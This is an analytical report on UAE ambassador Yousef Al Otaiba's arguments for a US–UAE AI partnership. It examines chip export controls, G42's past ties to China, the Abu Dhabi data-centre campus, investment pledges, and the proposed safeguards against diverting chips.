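# Yousef Al Otaiba's case for a US–UAE partnership on artificial intelligence

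## What has Otaiba said about AI, and how has his case changed since 2024?

Yousef Al Otaiba has been the United Arab Emirates' ambassador to the United States since 28 July 2008, according to the UAE Embassy's biography, *Yousef Al Otaiba*. Before that, he spent eight years as director of international affairs for Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, who is now the country's president. He has held ministerial rank since 4 November 2017, when Sheikh Khalifa, then president, promoted him by decree, according to the embassy's *Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba Promoted to Minister* (2017). The embassy credits him with a critical role in the 2009 agreement that opened American civilian nuclear technology to the UAE, and he now uses that agreement to argue his case on computer chips.

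Since 2024 Otaiba has publicly argued, in op-eds, speeches, embassy statements and letters to business groups, that the UAE should have advanced American AI chips and host American computing power. Because he speaks for a government that wants something from Washington, these sources are good evidence of what Abu Dhabi would like Americans to believe, but much weaker evidence that his claims are true.

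### Chips, export licences and G42

Training and running AI models takes processing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips that data centres hold by the thousand. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. A government that wants an AI industry has to buy these chips or rent time on someone else's, and the UAE depends on the US government for both.

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips mainly because of China. Fortune (2023) described the controls as an attempt to keep an American lead by limiting the technology China can get. A ban on sales to China does little good if a third country buys the chips and passes them on, or lets Chinese users log in to them from abroad. So the Biden administration also limited sales to countries that might transfer chips, as the editor's note to Adamson's *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (2025)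 explains. Where the limits apply, an American supplier needs an export licence, permission from the Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a given buyer abroad. Officials fear diversion, in which controlled technology, or access to it, reaches a party that nobody approved.

Some in Washington feared that China could get American chips through the Gulf, Axios reported in *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). That worry applies directly to the UAE, which remains a close economic partner of China and keeps military ties with it.

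Much of the suspicion has centred on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used to hold stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. More seriously, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* says that American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly supplied the Chinese company Huawei with technology that China's military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

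G42 has since changed course. In *The U.A.E.'s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a trade body that promotes business between the two countries, traces the change to late 2022, when G42 opened talks with American cloud providers. G42 chose Microsoft and moved away from Chinese hardware. In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board.

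### 2024: shared rules and fair access

In the same month, the UAE Embassy published *Forging the Future of AI Together* (2024), a white paper with a foreword by Otaiba. It is closer to a brochure than a policy document, with many pages on joint projects involving Microsoft, NASA, the Cleveland Clinic and others, and only a few sentences on policy. In the foreword, Otaiba calls advanced technology the newest pillar of the US–UAE relationship. The embassy writes that the two governments are working on a common regulatory framework to protect intellectual property and data, ease commercial deals and secure national interests. G42's American partnerships comply with US licensing through a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of rules that G42 itself created for holding controlled technology. A year later, Otaiba based most of his argument on that phrase.

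Otaiba made the fuller case in *AI's Future Is Being Forged by the US and the UAE*, which Bloomberg Opinion published on 30 April 2024 for an international business readership. The Microsoft deal prompted the article. He presented the deal as a model and proposed a "playbook" for AI with four principles.

The first principle is cooperation between governments. Otaiba claimed that the UAE and the United States agree that the AI era must be more equitable, with a narrower digital divide and more national control over data. He pledged that the UAE would offer poorer countries compute, open-source models and financial support, and he said that the two governments were finalising an agreement on the ethical and fair use of AI. The second principle is that countries should supply the large amount of energy data centres need without giving up climate goals. Here he pointed to the UAE's solar arrays,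 nuclear programme and grid. The third is social benefit, meaning AI for health care, education and climate, with assured access for "middle powers and the Global South". The fourth is capital on a scale that requires both public and private money, to which the UAE would contribute "hundreds of billions of dollars".

He raised access for poorer countries under both the first and third principles, which suggests he considered it important. He did not mention export licences, China or diversion. Yet the deal he was praising had forced G42 to break with Huawei, according to The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers*.

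Staff of the House Select Committee on China travelled to the region on 16–19 July 2024 to look into transfers of advanced chips to the Gulf. A committee spokesperson, speaking to Reuters anonymously, said that Otaiba had "personally intervened" to stop them meeting senior G42 employees and Emirati officials, and that the refusal had raised "even more concerns". The embassy replied that it had heard of the trip only at the last minute and that Emirati officials had already met the committee's members and staff several times. In that reply, as reported by The Media Line, the embassy did not deny that he had intervened. Otaiba's part in the AI relationship therefore goes beyond writing about it, and by the committee's account he at least once made it harder for congressional staff to ask questions about security.

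### 2025: chip security and American jobs

In February 2025, the journalist Hadley Gamble interviewed Otaiba at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. They mostly discussed diplomacy, Gaza and the new Trump administration, as Dennehy reported in *UAE to seek common ground with Trump on Gaza, envoy says* (2025). Otaiba also said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model apparently built at lower cost, would not change the UAE's approach, and that if "our dreams come true" the country would be "hands down, the most important AI hub in the world".

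The main change in Otaiba's argument came in May 2025. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced the AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework for cooperation on AI. Its first big project was the UAE-US AI Campus, a data-centre complex planned to reach five gigawatts. Within days, the American press was again raising fears of Chinese access. On 28 May the embassy published Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). Combs's *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US* (2025), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, covered it almost entirely as a statement about security.

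That is a fair description. About half the text deals with keeping chips safe. The Regulated Technology Environment, which the embassy had presented in 2024 as G42's own creation, now applies to all "approved UAE organizations" that acquire controlled American technology, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. Otaiba adds that none of this is new, since the UAE already operates advanced American weapons and runs a civilian nuclear programme under strict safeguards. (A second version of the statement on the embassy's site, with the same title and date, names the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE data centre as the first project, where the other names the whole campus.)

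Soon after the visit, Otaiba made his case to the more conservative readers of Fox News. His *US and UAE forge groundbreaking high-tech partnership based on AI* opens with Trump and then says the alliance is "poised to create tens of thousands of high-tech, energy and manufacturing jobs". He describes the critics as "a handful of U.S. voices", says that the UAE understands their concerns, and repeats the security passage from the May statement nearly word for word. He also cites as evidence an Emirati office for export control and non-proliferation, a quarter-century of operating American defence technology such as F-16 fighters, and the 2009 nuclear agreement.

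Otaiba also reused examples from 2024 to make different points. In Bloomberg, he presented nuclear power as a source of low-carbon electricity for data centres. By May 2025, he was citing it as proof that the UAE can be trusted with sensitive American technology. He had used GlobalFoundries, a New York chipmaker in which the Emirati sovereign fund Mubadala has long invested, as an example of Emirati money reviving American industry while Emiratis learned the trade. In the Fox op-ed, he says the company makes "America's most classified microchips" and presents this as confirmation of mutual trust. His later case leaves out climate goals and open-source models. It still includes poorer countries, but less prominently, as customers whom American cloud companies will serve from Abu Dhabi.

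Some of this is surely due to audience, since op-eds for Fox and Bloomberg would differ even if nothing had happened in between. But his situation had also changed. In April 2024 he was celebrating an investment that Microsoft had already announced. In May 2025 he was defending a plan against people who wanted to slow the large chip shipments it depended on, and those shipments still needed licences.

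G42's licences were slow to come. In October 2025 the company was reportedly left out of a deal to export Nvidia chips to a limited set of firms in the UAE, and a spokesperson pointed to its "gold-standard" security measures, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In November the US granted the authorisation that Otaiba wanted. He welcomed it in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), where he made the same argument as G42 in the same words, writing that the two countries were setting "a new 'Gold Standard' for securing AI models, chips, data and access".

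### 2026: "all in on American tech"

In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates joining* Pax Silica (2026) resembles Otaiba's 2024 writing more than anything else he has written since. He hopes innovation will stay open, developers will proceed responsibly, and "shared standards" will guide them. He does not say what the standards would be, and he does not repeat the promise of access for poorer countries.

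Otaiba made the strongest version of the new case in a speech in Washington on 8 May 2026 at the AI+ Expo, a technology and policy fair. The embassy published it as *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026). "The UAE is all in on American tech," he said. "We are not hedging." He announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, spoke of thousands of jobs across America, and called the UAE's security arrangements a gold standard. He also cited the UAE's departure from OPEC, the oil producers' organization, as a sign of which group of countries it now wants to belong to.

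The embassy's 2024 white paper quoted G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying "we made our bet" and that the world's most advanced AI companies were around Silicon Valley. That bet was the company's, and Otaiba himself was then writing about work with "the US and other partners". By 2026 he was declaring the commitment on behalf of the country. The speech also describes the rest of the world differently. In 2024 the UAE was going to supply poorer countries with compute and open models. In the speech, "American technology" can serve roughly half the world's population from Abu Dhabi, and the UAE contributes the location, money and security.

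On 10 July the United States added the UAE to Country Group A:5, the group its export rules treat most favourably, though with special limits for the UAE. The change made it easier to export Nvidia AI chips, military equipment and satellites to the country, as Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) on the decision does not mention AI. He bases his case on loyalty across six American administrations, a $23.8 billion American trade surplus, and the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, a designation for close military cooperation that only one other country holds. His op-ed for The Baltimore Sun on America's 250th anniversary presents AI as one of several fields of partnership, alongside space and health care, according to the summary in UAE Preferred's *As America Marks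 250 Years, UAE Reaffirms Commitment to the Next Chapter*.

He also writes directly to American companies through the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. Otaiba's *Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community* (2026) of 17 March went out during Iran's missile and drone attacks on the UAE. Another letter with the same title, dated 19 October, told members that Emirati investment in the United States was ahead of its first-year targets, which he did not disclose, and that plans had continued despite the regional conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. He again cited the safeguards of the nuclear agreement as a precedent for sharing sensitive technology. This account comes from a minor outlet, EconoTimes, in *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026). The National's report, Combs's *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation,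 Yousef Al Otaiba says* (2026), quotes him calling the partnership "stronger and more determined than ever". His message seems to have been mostly reassurance for readers who already do business with the UAE.

### AI risk and the promised ethics agreement

Otaiba gave his plainest warning about AI in the 2024 Bloomberg op-ed. He wrote that the technology "can proliferate at a speed that was unthinkable just a decade ago", far beyond physical checks and boundaries, and that governments must race to limit its harm as well as to realise its potential. He did not specify the harms, but he went on to ask about who controls data and computing power and what rules would make access fair, so he seems to have been worried about how AI spreads and who ends up holding it.

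Otaiba's remedy was a bilateral agreement on the ethical and fair use of AI, with standards for data protection, security and reliability, and support for joint research, education and funding. It was also meant to serve as a basis for more commercial deals. It is hard to establish what became of it. When Sheikh Mohamed visited Washington in September 2024, the two governments issued a joint statement titled *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, and the two leaders issued a broader one. According to the Business Council, the two statements noted deep cooperation on AI. The AI statement is the best candidate for what Otaiba had promised, but nothing shows that it was the finished agreement, with standards, that he had described. He does not cite it in his later statements on AI and chips, although he does cite the Major Defense Partner designation,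 made the same month.

Like the promised ethics agreement, the AI Acceleration Partnership of 2025 is a framework between governments. But Otaiba presents it as a matter of investment and chip security, and in describing it, he does not mention ethical use. When its working group first met, in April 2026, the two sides discussed how to make licensing more predictable, according to UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens 'Ironclad' Partnership* (2026). The chip deal may have superseded the ethics agreement, or officials may have incorporated parts of one into the other.

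From May 2025 on, the danger Otaiba discusses is diversion of the technology or unauthorised access to it, and the rules he describes govern who may hold and access it. He says much less about what people may do with the models.

None of the Bloomberg and Fox op-eds, the embassy statements or the AI+ Expo speech discusses loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. The embassy's 2024 white paper comes closest, quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the world will need "a unified policy to rein in future advances in AI" and that the UAE could be a testing ground for it. Otaiba's silence doesn't show whether the subject worries him, because an ambassador who is pressing for chips has little occasion to raise it.

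## What does he say the UAE offers, and how much has been delivered?

In return for chips, Otaiba offers money for American industry, and land and electricity in Abu Dhabi for American cloud companies. He also says the UAE took AI seriously earlier than most governments did, which is largely true.

### The national AI strategy

At the AI+ Expo in May 2026, Otaiba reminded his audience that the UAE had appointed the world's first AI minister, Omar Al Olama, in 2017 and had built the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence from nothing. Also in 2017, the government issued its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, in which it set eight objectives and projected that AI would add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to the economy. Government strategists have since set a target for AI to account for 20% of non-oil output by 2031, according to *The United Arab Emirates'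 AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It will be hard to tell whether the country has reached either figure, because economists have no agreed way to measure AI's share of output.

The UAE also has its own language models. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, has released the Falcon family for anyone to download. Falcon gave some substance to Otaiba's 2024 promise of open-source models for poorer countries.

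In his speech, Otaiba quoted *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a report from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. It describes the UAE's AI playbook as one of the most ambitious among emerging economies, which Otaiba said "may understate the case". The report discloses that Google funded it and that the UAE embassy supports other work by the centre that produced it.

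The scores are also less flattering than the quotation suggests. The UAE's total is 17.3 out of 25, in the second-highest of five bands. The country gets full marks for long-term vision but only 2 out of 5 for its pool of AI talent, since it depends heavily on expatriates. Its energy and water infrastructure gets only 2.5, even though Al Otaiba is offering to power other people's data centres.

### How the money reaches American AI

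The two Abu Dhabi investors that matter most are Mubadala and MGX. Mubadala belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a brother of the president, became its chairman in 2023. Mubadala and G42 founded MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI, and its assets are expected to reach $100 billion eventually. Sheikh Tahnoon heads MGX and chairs G42, and CSIS reports an estimate that he oversees $1.5 trillion of sovereign wealth. He therefore controls much of the money Otaiba offers and leads the company that most wants the chips Otaiba is requesting.

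MGX has put that money into American AI infrastructure and companies. In September 2024 it launched an infrastructure fund with Microsoft and the investment firms BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners, starting with $30 billion of equity and aiming for as much as $100 billion of investment. In January 2025 it became one of the first four equity funders of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build American data centres for OpenAI. It also has stakes in OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the data company Databricks, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026). MGX has also done business with a Trump family company. Mubadala's asset-management arm co-led a $1.375 billion round for Crusoe, a data-centre start-up, and joined a $16 billion round for Waymo, which makes self-driving cars.

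Most of these figures are for whole deals, and the Emirati share is smaller and often undisclosed. Some of the deals also only transfer ownership, as when MGX and the American firm Silver Lake bought 51% of Altera, a chip business, from Intel. Any new factories or jobs would have to come later. Stargate is a better example of new construction. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centres partly through satellite images. In April 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* judged that work had begun across the country with enough time left to finish by 2029, although financing, equipment and local opposition could still cause trouble.

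The UAE has also promised to support data centres in the United States that at least match its own in size and computing capacity, the White House said, according to EconoTimes. Estimates for one gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus run from $30 billion to $38 billion, so matching all five gigawatts would cost roughly $150 billion to $190 billion. The UAE might not pay all of that, since "support" could mean either funding a data centre outright or taking a small stake in one. The commitment also grows with what the UAE builds at home, so it stays small while construction in Abu Dhabi is slow.

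MGX owns part of OpenAI and helps to pay for its American data centres, and OpenAI will be the anchor tenant of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, including one with Mubadala. At about the same time, funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). These ties give both parties reasons to continue the partnership, but they also mean that some Emirati investment in America may return to Abu Dhabi as rent.

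### The $1.4 trillion pledge

The largest figure Otaiba cites is the UAE's March 2025 commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output of somewhat more than $500 billion.

The country could not pay this from income alone, so Otaiba points to its savings. He puts Emirati sovereign wealth at more than $2 trillion. But he also told the AI+ Expo that the UAE already had a trillion dollars invested in the United States, and Emirati officials repeated that figure in New York in November (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*). If most of that trillion belongs to the sovereign wealth funds, they have perhaps another trillion elsewhere, which is less than the pledge. A 5% return on $2 trillion would add $100 billion a year, which is less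 than $140 billion even if the funds invested all of it in the United States.

To reach $1.4 trillion, the UAE would need to borrow, count its partners' money, or sell American assets it already owns and count the reinvested proceeds as new. None of these is improper, and large investors do all three, but they would let the UAE meet its promise with much less than $1.4 trillion of its own new money.

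The Business Council also describes the pledge as covering purchases from the United States, as well as investment in it. It counts "more than $100 billion in investments, purchases, and deals" in the year after President Trump's visit in May 2025. The list includes Boeing orders from three Emirati airlines worth about $65 billion in total. Buying planes is not investing in America in the usual sense, and airlines pay for most of an order as the planes arrive over many years. The list also includes money going the other way, such as Microsoft's plan to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE.

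It helps to sort the deals by how far they have gone:

- **Announced:** the $1.4 trillion itself, and plans to raise Emirati investment in American energy from $85 billion to about $440 billion by 2035, which would cover a quarter of the pledge. Space42, an Emirati company, and Viasat, an American one, have agreed to set up a satellite venture that could receive $1 billion of equity once they meet the closing conditions.
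- **Contracted:** the aircraft orders, and the $2.25 billion purchase of Traverse Midstream, an Oklahoma pipeline company, which was still going through in May 2026.
- **Completed:** the Altera purchase, and an 11.7% stake in the first phase of Rio Grande LNG, a gas-export project in Texas, which XRG, the international arm of Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has bought.

Some of the completed deals are large, but there is no public total for money spent. Otaiba said in February 2026 that investment was "right on track", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Exports and Investments Surge as U.A.E. Delivers on Promises* (2026). By October he was calling it ahead of target and putting spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. EconoTimes pointed out that he did not show how the projects he listed added up to that amount. The UAE may be ahead of its targets if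 they start low, but that would not show that it is investing $140 billion a year. The Business Council's own total, which includes purchases, may not reach that level either.

Independent checks are scarce. American statistics on foreign direct investment count only stakes of at least 10%, so they miss much of what a sovereign fund owns. CSIS estimated total Emirati investment in AI at many tens of billions of dollars, possibly the low hundreds of billions. The embassy helped arrange some of the meetings behind that study, which predates the $1.4 trillion pledge. Still, the estimate seems a better guide to the scale of AI investment than the pledge, most of which may have little to do with AI.

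### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE's main offer on its own soil is the UAE-US AI Campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for five gigawatts of data centres on ten square miles, built by G42 and run with American companies. Only American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud services) and other approved cloud providers are supposed to have access to the campus's computing power. Ray and colleagues put the capacity of all existing data centres in the UAE at 414 megawatts, about a twelfth of the plan.

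Khazna Data Centers is developing the first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, with G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Microsoft and other companies have shown interest in using part of the wider campus.

The first 200 megawatts, 4% of the full plan, were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, published on UAE Preferred, the embassy's investment platform. In May, Otaiba said they would come online "very soon". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* later raised the figure to 500 megawatts coming online in 2026, without explaining the change. In late October, after the third quarter had ended, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were still expected later in the year.

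As of 23 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the power in use at the site as zero. Epoch expected the first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts, to start operating in December. Its latest satellite image was a year old by then, so it could have missed an early start, but its figures are the best available evidence.

The campus looks very unlikely to reach 500 megawatts in 2026. Epoch estimates that each of the first two buildings provides about 100 megawatts and takes about a year and a half to build. Reaching 500 megawatts would take three more, and in November 2025 Epoch's analysts saw no clear sign of work on a third building. Even if work on all three had started that month, they would have been ready around May 2027. The embassy may be counting something else, such as grid connections or data centres at other sites, but it refers to the campus. Epoch's median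 estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

The other four gigawatts are further off and may not be built on this site. After the Iran war, the UAE is likely to spread them over several locations, sources told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The sources said the first phase would go ahead with added protection, and G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Otaiba says the five-gigawatt campus is under construction, but that describes only the one-gigawatt first phase, and satellite images from 2025 clearly showed only two of its buildings.

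### Power and the climate promise

In 2024, Otaiba promised to protect climate goals with solar and nuclear power. In 2025, the Commerce Department said the campus would also use gas. It said the mix would minimise carbon emissions but did not give each source's share, which makes Otaiba's promise hard to test.

At full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country's four nuclear reactors, at Barakah, can produce about 5.6 gigawatts, enough to run five gigawatts of data centres. But homes and businesses already use that electricity. If the campus takes it, another plant has to replace it, probably by burning gas. Generating one gigawatt continuously from gas releases roughly three to four million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

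New solar power is a better answer. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, has raised $5 billion from banks for a project that combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with a 19-gigawatt-hour battery (Nagraj, 2026, *Masdar secures funding for $6.1bn 'round-the-clock' clean energy project*). Panels in the Gulf average perhaps a quarter of their rated output over a full day, so the project would supply a little over one gigawatt continuously, enough for Stargate UAE if nobody else used the power. The full campus would need four or five such projects, which would cost $25 billion to $30 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of the data centres.

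So the UAE can afford to keep Otaiba's 2024 promise and is building some of what it would need. Whether it keeps the promise depends on how much new clean power it adds for the campus. In July 2026 the embassy's commercial attaché was promoting a "diverse energy mix", a term that can include gas (Combs, 2026, *UAE's diverse energy mix and US partnerships will bolster AI goals*).

Water is a second constraint. Cooling data centers in the Gulf summer takes a lot of it, and desalination adds to the demand for electricity. Ray and colleagues note that Emirati funds have invested in closed-loop cooling, which uses less water.

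### "Half the world's population"

Otaiba's claim about how many people Abu Dhabi can serve appears to come from the campus announcement, in which the Commerce Department wrote of "nearly half of the global population living within 3,200 km" of the UAE.

The number is too high. Ray and colleagues, in the report that Otaiba praised, count nearly three billion people within the same distance, or a little over a third of humanity. The circle includes most of India, along with Pakistan, Iran, Turkey, Egypt and much of East Africa, but leaves out Bangladesh, Indonesia, Nigeria and nearly all of China.

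The circle matters because of latency, the delay while a signal travels. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it covers 3,200 kilometres in 16 milliseconds and makes the round trip in 32. Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so 50 to 80 milliseconds is more realistic. The east coast of the United States is about 11,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so the round trip takes at least 110 milliseconds and often closer to 200. A user near the UAE therefore saves about a tenth of a second on each exchange.

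For most uses of AI this hardly matters. Developers can train a model anywhere, because no user is waiting for a reply. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, and an agent on a long task takes minutes or hours. Delay matters more in spoken conversation and live translation, because people usually reply to each other within about a fifth of a second and notice when a machine is slower. Vehicles and robots need even faster responses, so engineers generally put the computing that controls them on board or close by, not 3,000 kilometres away. Some customers may have a legal reason to want a data centre in the region, if their governments restrict where data may go, but a circle on a map does not show which governments would allow their data to be held in Abu Dhabi.

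Computing capacity is a bigger obstacle to serving three billion people than distance is. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to provide as much computing power as about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. That is equivalent to about one chip for every 12,000 people. The full gigawatt would provide about one for every 1,500.

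## How would American chips in the UAE be kept secure?

Otaiba's safeguards have to stop anyone from shipping the chips on to China and stop Chinese users from logging in to them from abroad, which is much harder to spot.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

Al Otaiba's main answer is the Regulated Technology Environment, which includes security protocols, outside audits and government oversight. In the Fox op-ed, he added that the "direct involvement of leading U.S. companies" would protect the chips further. He did not name the auditors or say what a company would lose if it failed an audit.

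G42's data centres give a better idea of what the protocols involve. Semafor reported in October 2025 that the company uses only Western-made hardware, to avoid Chinese backdoors, and screens customers, workers and visitors. It does not allow Chinese nationals to work there. It encrypts its computing systems and keeps them physically separate from the cooling system and security cameras, so that an intruder who gets into the cooling system cannot reach the servers. G42 also monitors the computing load in real time for changes that might mean a customer is training a very large model.

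These measures should work well against theft. The racks that hold the newest chips weigh more than a tonne, and an auditor can check the chips against a list of serial numbers. The most important measure against remote use is screening customers, which depends on how much G42 knows about who owns each customer. A Chinese company could rent computing power through a subsidiary in another country or a newly registered firm in Dubai, and its work might look like any other customer's.

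American operators have their own incentive to follow the rules, which audits do not provide. Microsoft and Oracle are subject to American courts and have far more to lose at home than they could earn from a forbidden customer in Abu Dhabi. But this incentive protects only the chips they run, and G42 also wants chips of its own.

### The Microsoft agreement and G42's monitoring system

Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the two companies developed it, in consultation with both governments. It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that the Biden White House's technology adviser, Tarun Chhabra, called the deal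 a "positive development" because Microsoft was replacing Huawei.

In February 2026, G42 announced plans to build a monitoring system called a Common Operating Picture. The system is supposed to track every job on a cluster of chips, down to the token (the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes). Cryptography would make the records hard to forge, software would continuously check that only authorised customers were using the chips, and American partners would be able to watch in real time. The UAE Embassy now says G42 is piloting the system.

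This is the only safeguard designed mainly to catch remote misuse, and it would be a real advance if it worked as described. But a cryptographic record can show only that a particular account ran a particular job, not who is behind the account. The system also covers only the clusters that G42 owns and uses. G42 can presumably stop taking part, since Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the pilot was "on a voluntary basis", according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

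The US export rules are public, and the Commerce Department enforces them with the help of an export control officer posted in the UAE. The department can also attach conditions to an export licence, which bind the company that accepts them. The assurance agreement binds Microsoft and G42, but outsiders know its contents largely from the parties' descriptions. The Regulated Technology Environment depends on oversight by both governments, and Otaiba has not explained how they divide it.

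The embassy also counts membership of Pax Silica among the UAE's security commitments. This group of trusted suppliers includes Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, but the embassy's description of it includes no inspections of data centres or penalties for diverting chips.

### Do the precedents carry over?

Otaiba's best precedent is the 2009 nuclear agreement. The UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two steps that can turn a power programme into a weapons programme, and accepts international inspections. Specialists have long called the agreement the "gold standard" for nuclear cooperation, and Otaiba and G42 presumably borrowed the phrase for chip security.

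The nuclear agreement is good evidence that the UAE will accept strict limits in return for American technology, but it works less well as a model for chips. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies and watch them with cameras, and a country with no enrichment or reprocessing plant would find it hard to turn its reactor fuel into a bomb. There is no comparable step to give up with chips, because the same hardware can help design a drug or a missile. A user in Shenzhen can also rent that hardware remotely, without moving anything across a border.

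The American weapons Otaiba cites, F-16 fighters and the THAAD missile defence system, are a weaker precedent. Unlike an F-16, a chip in the UAE can be used over the internet by someone in Beijing. The aircraft also depend on American spare parts and support, so Washington can make them hard to use, but it has less control over a chip once it is running. Its leverage comes mostly from the next shipment, which the UAE will want because chips become outdated within a few years. Otaiba also leaves out the F-35 stealth fighter. Talks on selling it to the UAE stalled in 2021, partly because American officials worried about Huawei equipment in Emirati phone networks.

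GlobalFoundries is an example of how an Emirati investor can own much of a company that makes secret American chips. But the company does its classified work in the United States, under American law. Its example supports the case for Emirati investment in American factories, and perhaps for American-run data centres in Abu Dhabi, but it is little evidence of how G42 would protect chips in its own buildings.

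The embassy also cites Abu Dhabi's airport, where American customs officers inspect passengers and enforce American law on Emirati soil. This example fits better than Otaiba's usual precedents. If the UAE gave American inspectors similar powers inside its data centres, he would have a stronger answer to his critics than those precedents provide.

### G42's ties to China

Before late 2023, G42 bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, did AI research with Chinese companies and had ties to BGI, a Chinese genomics company. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that its ByteDance shares were worth about $100 million. It also cites a New York Times report that American officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence that China was using the company to spy on the United States. The officials feared that China might get advanced AI and Americans' genetic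 data through G42. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, replied that the company had always handled data carefully.

The allegation that G42's technology helped to improve Chinese missiles is more serious. According to the news site Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported that the technology included software to optimise the flight of the PL-15 and PL-17. The report relies on anonymous sources, and the alleged transfer took place before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers. If the report is true, G42 chose to share the technology, and locks and encryption would not have prevented that.

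The Wall Street Journal reported that American agencies had intercepted communications showing that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms, in an article quoted in an August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). G42 could have been either a target of this effort or a participant in it.

Semafor reported that G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023. The next month, G42 said publicly that it would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao said. He gave commercial as well as political reasons, saying that Chinese companies were "not leaders" in AI. By April 2024, G42 was selling its stakes in Chinese companies. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would break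 with China entirely.

Career staff at the Commerce Department had similar worries about the country as a whole. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports, citing three former officials and two other people, that the Trump administration ignored the staff's warnings when it eased the export rules in July 2026. Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, says that the UAE has long been a hub for smuggling controlled technology to China and the Middle East. She also says that it is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls.

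Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). The concern comes from both parties. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported that in 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, asked for "verifiable guardrails" on Gulf chip deals.

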